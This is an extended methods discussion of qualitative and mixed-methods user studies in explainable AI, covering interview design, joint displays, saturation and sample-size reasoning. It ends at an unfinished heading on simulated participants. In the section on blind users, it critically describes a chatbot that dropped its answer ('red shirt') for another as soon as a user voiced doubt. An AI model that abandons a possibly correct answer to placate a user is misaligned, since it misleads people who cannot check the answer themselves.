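One of the heating users, Isaad, saw no point in even the simple line chart. "A piece of information that doesn't drive a piece of action is pointless information," he said. Most of the other heating users were content to see what the heating app had learned about them. The bird-watchers, like Isaad, wanted information they could use. Before they saw any mock-up, all 20 wanted information that would help them get better identifications, and eight wanted the bird identification app to show how confident it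 was.

Many participants had already found ways to help the bird identification app or test its limits. One chose photographs that showed the bird from the side and brightened them before using the app. Others played it the sounds of other animals, or removed the location from a recording to see whether the answer changed. These habits are better evidence of what people need than their opinions of the mock-up explanations, because people had made this effort before anyone interviewed them.

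Kim and colleagues showed participants four mock-up explanations of real bird identifications. Two of the identifications were wrong. One explanation was a heatmap, which colours the important areas of the photograph. Another showed similar photographs, and a third listed weighted features such as "long beak". The fourth drew boxes around parts of the bird and matched each to the same part in other photographs. Fourteen participants preferred the boxes, partly because birders teach each other in much the same way. Many complained that the heatmap just highlighted the bird, and one asked of such explanations, "Does it make you take a different photo?"

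Unexpectedly, the most common intended use was learning to identify birds without the app. Fourteen participants hoped to do this, twice as many as planned to use the explanations to decide when to trust the app. It is not known whether they would have learned anything, because the researchers had no access to Merlin's model and designed the boxes themselves. A real system might match a wing to a branch. Two participants worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would teach people to misidentify birds.

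To catalogue what people do with information about an AI system, Mansi and colleagues showed static mock-ups of screens to nine doctors, for choosing a drug dose, and to five computer science teachers, for placing pupils in courses. Participants thought aloud about what each part of the screen was for and what they would do next. Their catalogue links 12 categories of information, in four groups, to 60 actions.

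There are three types of action. Some take place within the system, such as opening a patient's record, asking for more information about the AI or messaging another doctor, and others outside it, such as ringing a pharmacist or talking to a pupil's family. The rest are changes of mind. For example, one doctor would "trust the application more" after seeing which variables the model used, but admitted that this was not "an active verb".

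Participants called everything on the screen the "AI system", so a developer who asks whether "the AI" was helpful may get an answer about the contact button. The team's glossary, based on the interviews, distinguishes between outputs, decisions and outcomes. For example, a system's recommendation of 30 mg of penicillin is an output, the doctor's choice to prescribe 50 mg is a decision, and the patient's reduced pain is an outcome. By these definitions, Anna's SHAP chart explains only an output, her 52%. It does not show why the bank requires 60%, a requirement that is part of the decision and that she could challenge.

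The catalogue is limited as evidence about lay users because three of the five teachers taught some AI themselves, and the doctors are experts in the subject the system dealt with. It also records mostly what people said they would do. If trusting the system more counts as an action, an explanation could qualify as actionable just by reassuring people, as a placebic explanation might. Mansi and colleagues recommend that developers use the catalogue to state what action they expect each piece of information to lead to, and then watch whether users take it, which avoids this problem.

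### Questioning a chatbot without seeing the picture

People who cannot see a heatmap need another kind of explanation. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people in the United States who use screen readers, software that reads a screen aloud. All had used tools such as ChatGPT or Be My AI, which describes photographs. The participants discussed their own experience, then two imagined situations in which an explanation might be a detailed description, a rule, a comparison or a conversation.

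Participants strongly preferred conversation, partly because they could ask about the one object they cared about instead of relying on a description of the whole scene. They could also challenge an answer. One participant described asking, "Are you sure that's a red shirt?", after which the system apologised and called the shirt maroon.

Sakib and colleagues see this as a way for users to contest what the AI tells them, and it does give users more control than a fixed caption. But the change is weak evidence that the second answer was better, because a chatbot may change a correct answer just because the user doubted it. The blind participant couldn't check either colour by looking at the shirt, as a sighted user could, and had only the model's answers to go on.

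Some of the participants' other checks are sounder because they do not rely on the same model. One participant scanned the barcode on a can, then checked whether the AI's description matched. Another hung up and called a human volunteer when the AI behaved oddly with a document or money. A third photographed an object three or four times from different angles and believed an answer that kept recurring, which catches errors caused by a bad angle but not errors the model makes every time.

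Participants often blamed themselves when the AI failed. One explained this as "garbage in, garbage out", meaning poor lighting or the wrong distance. The researchers call this a self-blame bias and argue that it shields the model from criticism, but they did not examine the photographs, and some may have been bad. The bird-watchers also believed that better photographs led to better answers, and Kim and colleagues praised that as collaboration. But a sighted bird-watcher can see whether a picture is blurred, whereas a blind user cannot tell whether the photograph or the model is at fault. She could tell if the tool gave messages such as "this image is too dark to read".

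One person wanted a short description first, with an option to hear more. Theo wanted much the same from the heating app, where hardly anyone opened the extra detail. But a blind listener has a stronger reason to use the option, because she can't skim a long description as a sighted reader can. With only six interviews so far, the researchers cannot say how common any of these habits are. They expect the problem to grow as AI agents act on people's behalf, since someone can photograph a can three times but can't redo a purchase that an agent has already made.

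### How the setting changes what people want

The heating study provides the best evidence that what people want depends on the setting, because the same people used the same app under two sets of conditions. In the last four weeks, the researchers attacked the model six times in each home. They entered false temperature settings, sometimes hiding the traces, or tripled the energy prices for five hours. They had shown participants how to recognise an attack, and paid each household £10 for every attack it diagnosed correctly.

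People now had a reason to find out why the app was behaving as it did. The event log, previously the second least used part of the app, became one of the most used. The page with the line chart and the gauge was also used more, but most people still ignored the detailed charts.

The line chart helped some participants. When the target temperature in Maya's home fell to about 15 degrees, she suspected an attack. She saw on the chart that the model would choose 15 degrees at a price of around 30 pence, and correctly concluded that nothing was wrong. Maya and another participant, Simone, also worked out that somebody had tampered with the prices, because the model was responding to price as the chart showed it should, so the price itself had to be wrong.

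Other people drew unreliable rules for spotting attacks from the same page. Klara took a needle in the red part of the gauge as a sign of an attack, although a household's own choices could also put it there. Simone expected an attack on the model to make the line flatten or rise, which would not always happen. Every home had the charts, so we can't tell how many attacks people would have caught without them. The study does show that an explanation can help lay users with a task they care about, and that a simple chart helped them more than four detailed ones.

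Bird-watching carries less risk, and *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), a second paper on Merlin's users, describes the app as generally low-stakes. Users can therefore treat an explanation as a chance to learn, or do without one to preserve the mystery. One of the blind participants held the same tool to different standards depending on what was at stake. She would double-check anything medical, but did not care whether the AI had mistaken a Coke for a Pepsi.

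Higher stakes do not always make people more sceptical. The health workers in Uttar Pradesh were dealing with sick babies, yet one told Okolo and colleagues that "a machine can never be wrong". When the pictures contradicted what they knew about jaundice, workers doubted themselves rather than the app. All of them had struggled with the explanations but strongly favoured including them, though one said, "Keep it only if we can understand." They hoped to learn from the explanations and thought villagers would trust both the app and the workers more if villagers could see how the app reached a diagnosis.

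Most of the 35 workers had never heard of AI, so their trust in it came from thermometers and blood pressure monitors, which do work without explanations. Explanations might well help the workers persuade parents to take a baby to a doctor, but a picture that nobody can interpret correctly would be just as persuasive when the diagnosis was wrong. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a paper on AI role-play training for health workers in rural India, treats this tendency to defer as a current concern for chatbot design.

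Rollwagen and colleagues had 16 experienced hospital staff test a nurse-scheduling prototype. Eleven found the short reasons it gave for its suggestions useful, especially when these matched or added to what they already knew, but the reasons barely changed how many suggestions people accepted. Three complained of too much text, and a few never noticed the reasons. One participant thought the reasons would be most valuable to less experienced planners. That may be true, but the study could not test it because most participants were managers.

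## Combining numbers and interviews in one study

A mixed-methods study collects both numbers and qualitative data and combines them to answer one question. Rollwagen and colleagues recorded both the comments and the decisions of hospital staff using a scheduling prototype. They needed both to see that staff liked the prototype's reasons but hardly acted on them.

Combining the numbers with the text, which methodologists call integration, is essential to mixed methods. Suppose the bank adds a comment box to its satisfaction questionnaire. If it reports the average scores and prints three lively comments underneath, it has still only run a survey. With the same data, it could use mixed methods by coding all the comments and checking whether applicants who ask where to reply also rate the explanation as less useful.

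A comment box is still a poor substitute for an interview. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), a survey of how people judged different explanations, three participants wrote that they distrusted the AI or its explanations. One wrote, "AI should not be diagnosing." This participant may have objected to any use of AI in medicine, in which case a better explanation would have changed nothing, or may have disliked what this AI did. The study's design did not let the researchers ask which was true.

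### Four designs

In a **convergent** design, researchers collect numbers and qualitative data over the same period, analyse them separately and compare the results. The bank could send questionnaires to 200 refused applicants and interview 20 of them. This design suits a team that wants a broad picture quickly, but interviewers cannot ask about surprising scores because nobody has calculated the scores yet.

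An **explanatory sequential** design starts with the numbers and then uses interviews to explain them. If some applicants rate their understanding highly but fail the comprehension test, the bank can interview those people. Fetters, Curry and Creswell call it "connecting" when researchers use one set of data to choose the people who will supply the other. Buçinca and colleagues similarly held think-aloud sessions to explain the results of their food experiments, but they recruited new people for the sessions.

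Such interviews would help interpret the results of a recent experiment. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 128 people to rate explanation charts with and without accompanying text by a language model. With the text, ratings of understanding rose by 0.35 points and ratings of trust by 0.26, both on five-point scales. The gain was largest among people who had seen the fewest such charts before. But the team measured understanding only by how well people felt they understood, and acknowledges that its design could not objectively measure their ideas of how the model works. If researchers asked ten of the people with the largest gains to explain a chart in their own words, they could see whether the text had corrected misreadings or only made people more confident in them.

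An **exploratory sequential** design begins with interviews and suits studies where researchers do not yet know what to measure. Four of the six refused applicants in the thematic analysis wanted to answer the bank, a wish the satisfaction scale does not cover. The bank could write a statement such as "I know how to tell the bank that something is wrong" and put it to 2,000 people. Fetters and his co-authors call this "building" because one set of data shapes how researchers collect the other.

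In an **embedded** design, researchers place a smaller study of one kind inside a larger study of the other. For example, the bank might randomly assign 400 applicants to receive either a chart or a counterfactual, compare how many in each group successfully correct an error, and interview a dozen from each group during the experiment. This design is useful when researchers need an experiment to answer a question about cause and effect, but also need to know what happened to the participants, such as whether they opened the letter.

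### Scores beside themes

A joint display is a table or chart that brings a study's quantitative and qualitative results together. *Integrating Quantitative and Qualitative Results in Health Science Mixed Methods Research* examined 19 joint displays and found that side-by-side comparisons and tables giving statistics for each theme were especially common.

In an invented example of a side-by-side comparison, the bank sent 200 refused applicants their SHAP charts with a questionnaire and a short test, and interviewed 20 of them three weeks later.

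| Question | 200 applicants | 20 interviews | Taken together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people read the chart? | 3.1 of 8 test questions right | Nine took points for a percentage of their salary | Interviews identify a mistake to correct |
| Do they think the factors are fair? | Average 3.0 out of 5, with many 1s and 5s | People accept income but object to counting a single late payment | Interviews suggest why opinion is split |
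| Do they appeal? | 8% did | Most did not know they could | Interviews suggest a reason |
| Is the chart useful? | 78% agreed it was "useful to my goals" | Fourteen could not name anything they had done, or planned to do, with it | **Conflict** |

Ten times as many people answered the questionnaire in the last row, but that gives the bank more reason to believe it only if both methods measured the same thing. There are several reasons they may not have.

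The interviewees may be unusual, because people with a grievance are often more willing to talk. The bank should check how the fourteen answered the questionnaire. If only three of them called the chart useful, the interviews probably attracted dissatisfied applicants, and the 78% may be about right. If eleven did (79%), the same people gave both answers, and the conflict needs another explanation.

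Suppose it was eleven. Three weeks passed between the two answers, so some applicants may have planned to pay off a debt and then dropped the idea. Others may have called the chart useful because they wanted the bank to think well of them the next time they applied. An interviewer can look into both possibilities by showing applicants their first answer and asking what they had in mind, although someone who was flattering the bank may not admit it.

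People may also have understood "useful" in a way the bank did not intend. Anna might only have wanted to know that the bank had not mixed up her file with someone else's. The chart reassured her, so she agreed with the statement, and she has nothing further to do. In that case, both results are correct, but the bank can't cite the 78% as evidence that its chart helps people get loans.

The interview analysis may also be at fault. An applicant who concluded from the chart that an appeal would be hopeless used it to make a decision, but she has no action to report. If the team counted her among the fourteen, it should reread the transcripts and separate people who decided against acting from people who never considered it.

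Depending on which reading is right, the bank might leave the chart alone, reword the questionnaire, recode the interviews or add instructions for appealing. Averaging the two results, or dropping the less convenient one, would hide this choice. Such conflicts also occur in real studies. In the mushroom study, for example, the experts were much milder in their ratings than in their interviews.

### Interviews that changed the next experiment

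Binns and colleagues began a larger project with 19 think-aloud sessions on automated decisions. In one scenario, an airline's system had removed passengers from an overbooked flight. Almost everyone in the sessions found this very unfair, so the researchers dropped the scenario from their online experiments, where it would have left little room for an explanation to make a difference.

Participants' responses to the different types of explanation had also made the researchers suspect that comparing the types mattered, so they ran two experiments. In one, 325 people rated a series of decisions, and each person saw only one type of explanation or none. In the other, 65 people read about four lenders or insurers that had turned applicants down, each giving a different type of explanation.

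When people saw only one type of explanation, the type made little difference to their ratings of how just the decisions were. When they could compare types, the type affected most of the ratings, and people tended to judge explanations by similar example most harshly. Without the interviews, a team might have run only the larger experiment and concluded that the type of explanation hardly matters.

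The larger experiment is more relevant to Anna, because she gets one letter from one bank. People who see four explanations in a row can also guess what the researchers are interested in, which may exaggerate the differences between the explanations. The interviews led to a better experiment, but they could not show which of the two experiments is closer to ordinary life.

The sessions also cast doubt on the ratings. Both experiments included a question about whether the decision process was fair. In the sessions, one participant found this hard to answer because, in their view, a computer just does what someone tells it to do. Another called a decision "not fair at all really" but understandable for a business. A third thought an outcome was deserved by the computer model's standards, though perhaps not by a court's. An online participant who chose the middle of the scale may have thought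 the process was moderately fair, or that the question made no sense.

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) turned what people said into a computer model of their reasoning. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's output, such as whether it would classify a wine as high or low quality. Students saw five facts about each wine. In some rounds they also saw signed bars, as in Anna's SHAP chart, or unsigned bars, which showed only the facts that supported the AI's output, without showing what that output was.

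With signed bars, all the students roughly added them up. Unsigned bars led to three different strategies:

- **Adding from memory:** People tried to remember which way each fact usually counted, then added up the bars.
- **Recalling similar cases:** People looked at the facts with the longest bars and tried to remember an earlier case with similar values.
- **Matching the bars alone:** People looked for patterns in the lengths of the bars and ignored the facts behind them. One student decided that a wine was "type 1" whenever the bar for vinegar was longer than the bar for alcohol.

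Some students found the bars confusing and ignored them. They relied on a few facts that had seemed to matter in earlier cases, as did people who were given no explanation.

Anna's case shows how adding from memory can go wrong. Her signed chart has bars of −9, −8, −6 and +5. An unsigned chart of her refusal would show only 9, 8 and 6. A person who remembers that all three facts count against her adds them up to −23 and predicts a refusal. If they get any two directions wrong, the total is positive and they predict a loan.

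The researchers wrote this strategy as a formula:

P = σ(ζ × Σ aᵣyᵣ)

P is the probability that the person predicts one of the two outputs, here a loan. Each aᵣ is the length of a bar, and each yᵣ is +1 or −1, depending on which way the person thinks that fact counts. ζ is how strongly the person responds to the total, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives 50%. The model sets each yᵣ using simulated memories of earlier cases, which fade over time. The other strategies have their own formulas.

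The team then collected predictions from 335 people online and worked out which formula best matched each person's answers. Across three datasets, 37–39% of people looking at unsigned bars seemed to be adding from memory, 18–37% recalling similar cases, 3–7% matching the bars alone and 22–35% ignoring the bars. Adding from memory produced the most correct predictions.

The study needed both parts to produce this result. The scores could show that people predicted better with some charts than with others, but not what they were doing wrong. Twenty students from one university were too few to show how common each mistake was, and asking all 335 people to think aloud through 92 rounds each was not feasible.

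However, the program can match people only to strategies on its list. Bin Rawshan and colleagues name another plausible strategy that none of the 20 students used, and anyone online who did use it would have been put in the wrong group. The evidence that the formulas describe real reasoning is mixed. On one measure, the formulas fitted people's answers better than three standard machine-learning models did. On another, which penalises complicated models, two of the standard models did better for signed bars (21.3 and 22.3 against 25.7, where lower is better), although the paper's table marks 25.7 as the best.

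Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) used six interviews to decide what to test in *Interpreting Interpretability*, their study of data scientists. They asked people at a large technology company which problems came up in their daily work, then planted examples of these problems in census data on incomes. For instance, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, so a model trained on the data treated being 38 as a sign of a high income.

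Eleven other data scientists examined the model with one of two popular explanation tools while the researchers watched. On average, they found between two and three of the six problems, and only four noticed anything odd about age. Even so, the participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Their average score on the trust scale was 3.70 before they answered questions about the data and 3.90 afterwards.

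The test results alone showed that people trusted the tools too much, and the researchers learned why by listening to them. One participant saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another assumed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". They used the charts to explain away a fault that the charts should have helped them find. A designer who knew only the scores might have made the spike more visible, but the first participant had already seen it.

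The researchers next surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it as no less ready for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated its readiness highly. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score on a chart of a single prediction meant.

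The survey also showed that people who were more confident that they understood the charts read them more accurately (r = 0.49), so their ratings were informative. The eleven sessions might have left a different impression, but they included too few people to show this relationship. All the participants knew something about machine learning, so the study is not direct evidence about lay users, but there is little reason to think that Anna would read the charts better.

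### Reasons collected alongside scores

Researchers sometimes collect scores and the reasons for them in the same session. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues did this in *The Who in XAI* (2021) to compare people with and without a background in AI. The idea for the comparison came from comments in an earlier project. According to *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), these comments hinted that people who knew the technical side of computing saw the same explanations differently.

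Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. All three took the same steps. One gave reasons for its moves, another only described them, and the third displayed numbers that estimated how good each possible move was. Participants rated the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable they were, then ranked them and wrote their reasons.

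Both groups trusted the numbers more than was justified. Some people with a background in AI thought they could do more with numbers, for example if something went wrong. One person without such a background wrote of the robot that displayed numbers, "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

High ratings from these two people would look the same, even though the two need different help. The AI specialist needs to see how little the numbers explain, and the other person needs an explanation in words. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) warns that a dishonest company could exploit this faith in numbers by displaying manipulated ones. Participants gave their reasons in writing, so nobody could ask the specialist what she would do with the numbers if a robot got stuck, and an interviewer might have learned that she didn't know.

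*Explaining AI Without Code* has an embedded design but makes almost no use of its qualitative part. Ten novices and ten experts in machine learning tried DashAI, which lets people train models without programming and can display three types of explanation. They completed tasks, filled in questionnaires on satisfaction, trust and usability, and answered open questions in a short interview. The paper reports median satisfaction ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5, and success rates of 80% to 100% on the tasks that involved explanations. It includes no quotations or themes from the interviews.

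The study could have used participants' words to answer questions that the scores leave open. Participants could succeed at most of the tasks by displaying an explanation and interpreting it aloud, even if their interpretation was wrong. Someone who told the researcher that "income: −9" meant a nine per cent cut to her salary would have passed. The researchers heard people interpret the charts, so they could have assessed comprehension by coding each interpretation as right or wrong.

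The paper also describes novices as more positive than experts, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.082). Even if it is real, the ratings do not show whether novices found the explanations clearer or failed to notice what was missing. Kaur and colleagues found that people with more machine-learning experience were slightly less confident that explanations were reasonable (r = −0.17), which fits the second possibility. The data do not establish the paper's claim that explanations improved people's confidence in the system, because nobody filled in the trust questionnaire before seeing the explanations or used the program without them.

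### Objections to mixing methods

Most of the extra expense of adding interviews to a survey is in transcribing and coding, and in finding people who know both interviewing and statistics. Participant payments can be lower for interviews than for a survey. In *CoAX*, the 20 students in the think-aloud sessions received about $295 in total, and the 335 online participants received about £3,015. A bank with a small budget could follow the example of Kaur and colleagues, whose six opening interviews took about 40 minutes each. It is worth spending those four hours to find out whether a survey of thousands has the right questions.

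Another objection, which some evidence supports, is that researchers who divide their time between two methods do both badly. *The concept of integration in mixed methods research* (2022) notes that some published studies in physiotherapy and related professions show little understanding of integration. Mangold and colleagues, who reviewed 65 user studies of explainable AI, found a lack of validation and documentation, and a focus on particular measures instead of a wider view. Badly done interviews are not a reason to avoid interviews altogether, but a conference paper of fixed length has less room for each method when it reports two. Researchers can partly solve this by publishing the interview guide, codebook and transcripts separately, as the mushroom team did with the last two.

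Critics also suspect researchers of choosing quotations to decorate results they already had. Kaur and colleagues write that the tools' public availability swayed "several" of the eleven participants, so readers cannot tell whether that means three people or seven. They do, however, describe two exceptions, who used the tools too little because the explanations disappointed them. A useful check is to remove a quotation and see whether a finding disappears. Without the remarks about public availability, readers would lose one reason for the participants' misplaced trust. If a paper reports an average satisfaction of 4.2 and then quotes someone who "really liked it", removing the quotation would not remove a finding.

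The hardest objection to combining numbers and interviews is that the two kinds of research have incompatible standards of proof. A statistician may see 19 conversations as anecdotes, while a reflexive researcher may see no point in scoring agreement between coders. Kaur and colleagues tried to meet the statistician's standard. Two of them coded the survey's written answers for any sign of suspicion and reported perfect agreement (a kappa of 1) on 12% of the answers, or about 24 people. Few people in the survey voiced any suspicion, so this score may depend on a few obvious cases.

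Researchers can reasonably judge each part of a study by its own standards before combining the parts, and use each for a different purpose. Binns and colleagues needed their 19 sessions only to give them a good reason to test whether comparison affects people's judgements. They then tested this in the experiments.

This division of labour works less well when researchers measure a theme with a questionnaire, because a questionnaire statement is usually narrower than the theme behind it. For example, the bank's new statement about knowing how to tell the bank that something is wrong covers Anna and Ben. It does not cover Carla, who does not dispute the bank's facts but wants to question whoever decided how much income is enough.

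## How far findings from a few participants carry

Suppose the bank interviews nine refused applicants, and four of them misread the points on the SHAP chart as a percentage of their salary. To find out how many of its other applicants make this mistake, the bank would need statistical generalisation, in which researchers measure something in a random sample and calculate how far the figure for the whole population might differ.

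A manager at another bank wants to know whether her customers would misread such a chart. She cannot calculate the answer, so she has to compare the two banks' charts, letters and customers and judge whether they are similar enough. Methodologists call this transferability, and it depends on the first bank describing its chart and applicants in enough detail for her to make the comparison.

### What nine interviews can find

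If a share p of applicants has a problem, one interview misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent interviews all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one interview reveals the problem is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Applicants with the problem | Chance of finding it in 9 interviews | In 20 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96% | over 99% |
| 10% | 61% | 88% |
| 5% | 37% | 64% |
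| 1% | 9% | 18% |

Small studies are good at finding the worst faults in a chart. Nine interviews will almost certainly reveal a mistake that three in ten applicants make, but they will probably miss one that only one in a hundred makes.

The formula assumes that the bank picks applicants at random, which is rare in interview studies. It also assumes that the interviews are independent. In the heating study by McAreavey and colleagues, the 18 participants lived in ten homes, so for anything that couples had discussed, the study was closer to ten interviews than to 18. The formula also assumes that everyone who has the problem reveals it. If only half of them do, a 10% problem is as hard to find as a 5% one, and the chance of finding it in nine interviews drops from 61% to 37%.

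A team that only wants to find problems can do better than random sampling. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, found in simulations that choosing each participant to add new information took fewer interviews than choosing at random. The bank might deliberately include applicants who are over 70 or who read the letter in a second language, but it could not then use the same interviews to estimate how common a problem is.

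Even a random sample of nine gives a very poor estimate. Four out of nine is 44%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 79%. If the true share were 14%, four or more people in a sample of nine would make the mistake only about one time in 40, and if it were 79%, four or fewer would do so equally rarely. With 400 out of 900 applicants, the interval would be 41% to 48%. A unanimous result also leaves a wide range. All nine people whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed misjudged what they could learn about importance from the ICE curves, yet the interval for nine out of nine starts at 66%. Researchers should write "four of the nine applicants" and leave out the percentage.

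### When to stop interviewing

Nobody knows p in advance, so many interviewers plan by saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new codes or meanings. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles that had tested when this happens and found that it often comes within 9 to 17 interviews. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, give nine interviews for saturation of themes but 24 for saturation of meanings. After nine interviews, the bank may have heard that applicants want to reply to the chart, but it may not yet understand all their reasons.

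The number of interviews needed also depends on how similar the participants are. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes one project with a fairly uniform group and a focused aim that reached saturation by the twelfth of 60 interviews. Another project, which looked for themes that held across several cultures, needed 20 to 40.

The same article describes a stopping rule: analyse, for example, ten interviews, then continue until three more in a row add nothing new. By the formula above, a problem that affects one applicant in ten has a 25% chance of not appearing in any of the 13 interviews. Reaching saturation is therefore weak evidence that no uncommon problems remain. Still, if a team applies such a rule and reports the result, readers can check it. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest,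 Namey and Chen, 2020) gives a procedure for assessing saturation during or after data collection.

Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, question the idea of saturation and reject the assumption in its usual definition that themes "emerge" from the data. Someone who rereads Anna's transcript after a year of working on appeals may see something new in it, so the analysis has no natural end. They accept that saturation may make sense for some other kinds of thematic analysis, according to Simply Psychology's *Data Saturation In Thematic Analysis*, but complain that researchers often use it as a rhetorical device to justify a sample size. Their objection is weaker when the bank only wants a list of misreadings. David's belief that the bank took 6% off his wages was a mistake however anyone codes it, and interviewers can run out of new mistakes of that kind.

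An alternative is to judge a study's information power. The more relevant information each interview supplies, the fewer interviews the study needs. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* lists five considerations, which might apply to the bank as follows:

| Consideration | Fewer interviews | More interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | How applicants read one chart | How being refused credit affects people's lives |
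| Participants | All have received the chart | Few have received it |
| Theory | The team builds on an established one | The team starts without one |
| Quality of the conversation | People explain themselves at length | People give short answers |
| Analysis | A few cases in depth | Comparison across many cases |

Information power does not specify a required sample size, so a team could use it to defend almost any sample. Its advantage is that readers can dispute the team's reasons. For example, if the bank says that nine interviews were enough because the conversations were rich, but all the quotations are five words long, readers can question whether the conversations were rich.

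### Twenty interviews about AI in finance

In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance and asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. They justify the sample size in a typical way, by citing Hennink and Kaiser's range of 9 to 17 interviews. Most papers on explanations offer less justification, but the range shows only that other teams reached saturation with fewer people. Evite and colleagues do not report whether their own last interviews still produced new codes.

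Their group was also varied, with developers, analysts, managers and company leaders from banks, AI vendors and consultancies. Only two people had a role as an internal regulator. The researchers recruited first through their own professional network and social media, then through snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others. Four of the 20 worked at the same bank.

Evite and colleagues state that they are not aiming for statistical generalisation. They used the rankings mainly to get people talking and calculate no statistics from them. They also warn that most of the institutions were European and subject to strict rules. This matters for their main finding, that finance professionals treat accuracy and compliance as preconditions for using AI. One participant, describing a market with a "weak" regime, said that regulators there did not really ask how the model worked. A bank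 in such a market has good reason to doubt that the finding about compliance applies to it.

Another participant had shown SHAP charts to a business team that was used to regression coefficients, the weights in a simple statistical model. "The business would not understand it," he said. One account isn't enough to tell how often this happens. But the likely cause is that the team was used to coefficients, so a manager whose staff are too can reasonably expect them to have the same difficulty.

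Despite these precautions, the paper states that "finance professionals" do not experience explainability as a simple trade-off with accuracy, without specifying how many or where.

### Claims wider than the sample

User studies of explainable AI often make claims that reach beyond their participants. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. They classed a paper as unrestricted if it made at least one claim about people, users or experts in general, and 150 papers (68%) did. One stated that "people prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations", although the study had shown only what its participants preferred.

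In 194 of the papers (88%), including all 27 purely qualitative ones, the researchers gave no reason for the number of participants. Peters and Carman would have accepted almost any reason, even a limited budget. Of the 152 studies meant to cover only lay users, 107 contained no evidence that the researchers had asked participants whether they had a technical background.

Their test for unrestricted claims is much stricter, since one careless sentence is enough for a paper to fail. Authors could also pass by changing "prefer" to "preferred", which would make the claim more accurate without improving the evidence. Their finding that broader claims did not go with larger samples is fragile. Among the quantitative papers, the link was just short of significant (p = 0.061), but it became significant when they left out papers that had not been peer reviewed (p = 0.027).

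In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), Peters and Carman checked where participants came from in 206 papers from the same search, of which 99 gave no location. Of the other 107, 87 (81%) had participants only from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. 53 of them had participants from the United States. Of 34 literature reviews, 32 did not comment on the problem.

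Culture could matter because people differ in how they explain behaviour. When asked why a nurse helped a patient, people in the United States tend to mention her character or beliefs, while people in countries such as India and China more often mention her role. Peters and Carman suggest that some users might therefore prefer "the classifier's task is to do this" to "the classifier thinks this", but they found no study that had compared people's reactions to the two. The audit therefore shows that researchers have not looked for such differences, not that the existing results are wrong elsewhere. The health workers in Uttar Pradesh who saw symptoms in a LIME picture show how much can change with the setting, although their schooling and work probably mattered as much as their culture.

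McAreavey and colleagues reanalysed the data from the first audit and found only eight qualitative studies that included lay users, with a median of 11 participants. Nobody appears to have repeated either audit on more recent papers. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) comes closest, though it used different selection rules. It covers 121 studies with between 3 and 680 participants each. Only 34 of the studies reported how much participants knew about AI, which makes conflicting results hard to interpret. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many conflicts arise because the participants in different studies knew different things, and recommends repeating earlier studies with other groups.

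Some recent experiments do justify their sample sizes. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) aimed for 50 people in each of four groups, a number calculated to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of 8.6 percentage points. The calculation doesn't determine who should take part, and all 200 participants lived in the United Kingdom or the United States and had at least a bachelor's degree.

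### Students, paid workers and people with a stake

Students are the easiest participants for a university to find. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) recruited 28 student volunteers who were generally interested in AI research, and 18 of them gave themselves the highest rating for familiarity with language models. Failures among such well-prepared participants transfer to lay users better than successes do, because lay users probably can't use an explanation that these students can't, but may also be unable to use one that the students can.

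Paid online workers are more varied, but relying on them has its own problems. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, 53 of the 128 participants failed at least one of three attention checks. Excluding these 53 hardly changed the results. But more than half of the participants said they used explainable AI tools at least once a week, so either the group was very unusual or many of them did not understand the question.

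Older people are scarce on these platforms. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* ran a separate round of recruitment for people aged 55 and over, but only 62 of its 698 participants were 65 or older, compared with 222 aged 18 to 24. Another solution is to set quotas that match the national population, as *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) did in the United States. However, it then excluded 642 of 1,401 people under strict criteria, and the people who remain after such exclusions may be more careful readers than the population they are supposed to represent.

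The more serious difference is that paid workers have nothing at stake. Xuan and colleagues calculated that they needed 318 people to test their chatbot for credit explanations, and recruited 320. Of these, 81% had less than moderate familiarity with applying for a credit limit. Their results could show whether the chatbot helped people read a chart correctly, but they had no reason to care what it said about Alex. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) warns that online participants may lack the motivation for a demanding task. A refused applicant may be more motivated but also more upset, and either could change how she reads the chart.

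A participant's stake can be as small as the £10 rewards in the heating study. People with a real stake are harder to recruit, and McAreavey and colleagues suspect that lay users are less willing than experts to take part in long qualitative studies. For the bank, the best participants are its own refused applicants. Nine of them would be more useful than 300 strangers for finding out what people try to do after a refusal, but the larger sample would be better for comparing how well two versions of a chart prevent a known misreading, because chance differences between the groups would matter less.

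### Participants simulated by language models

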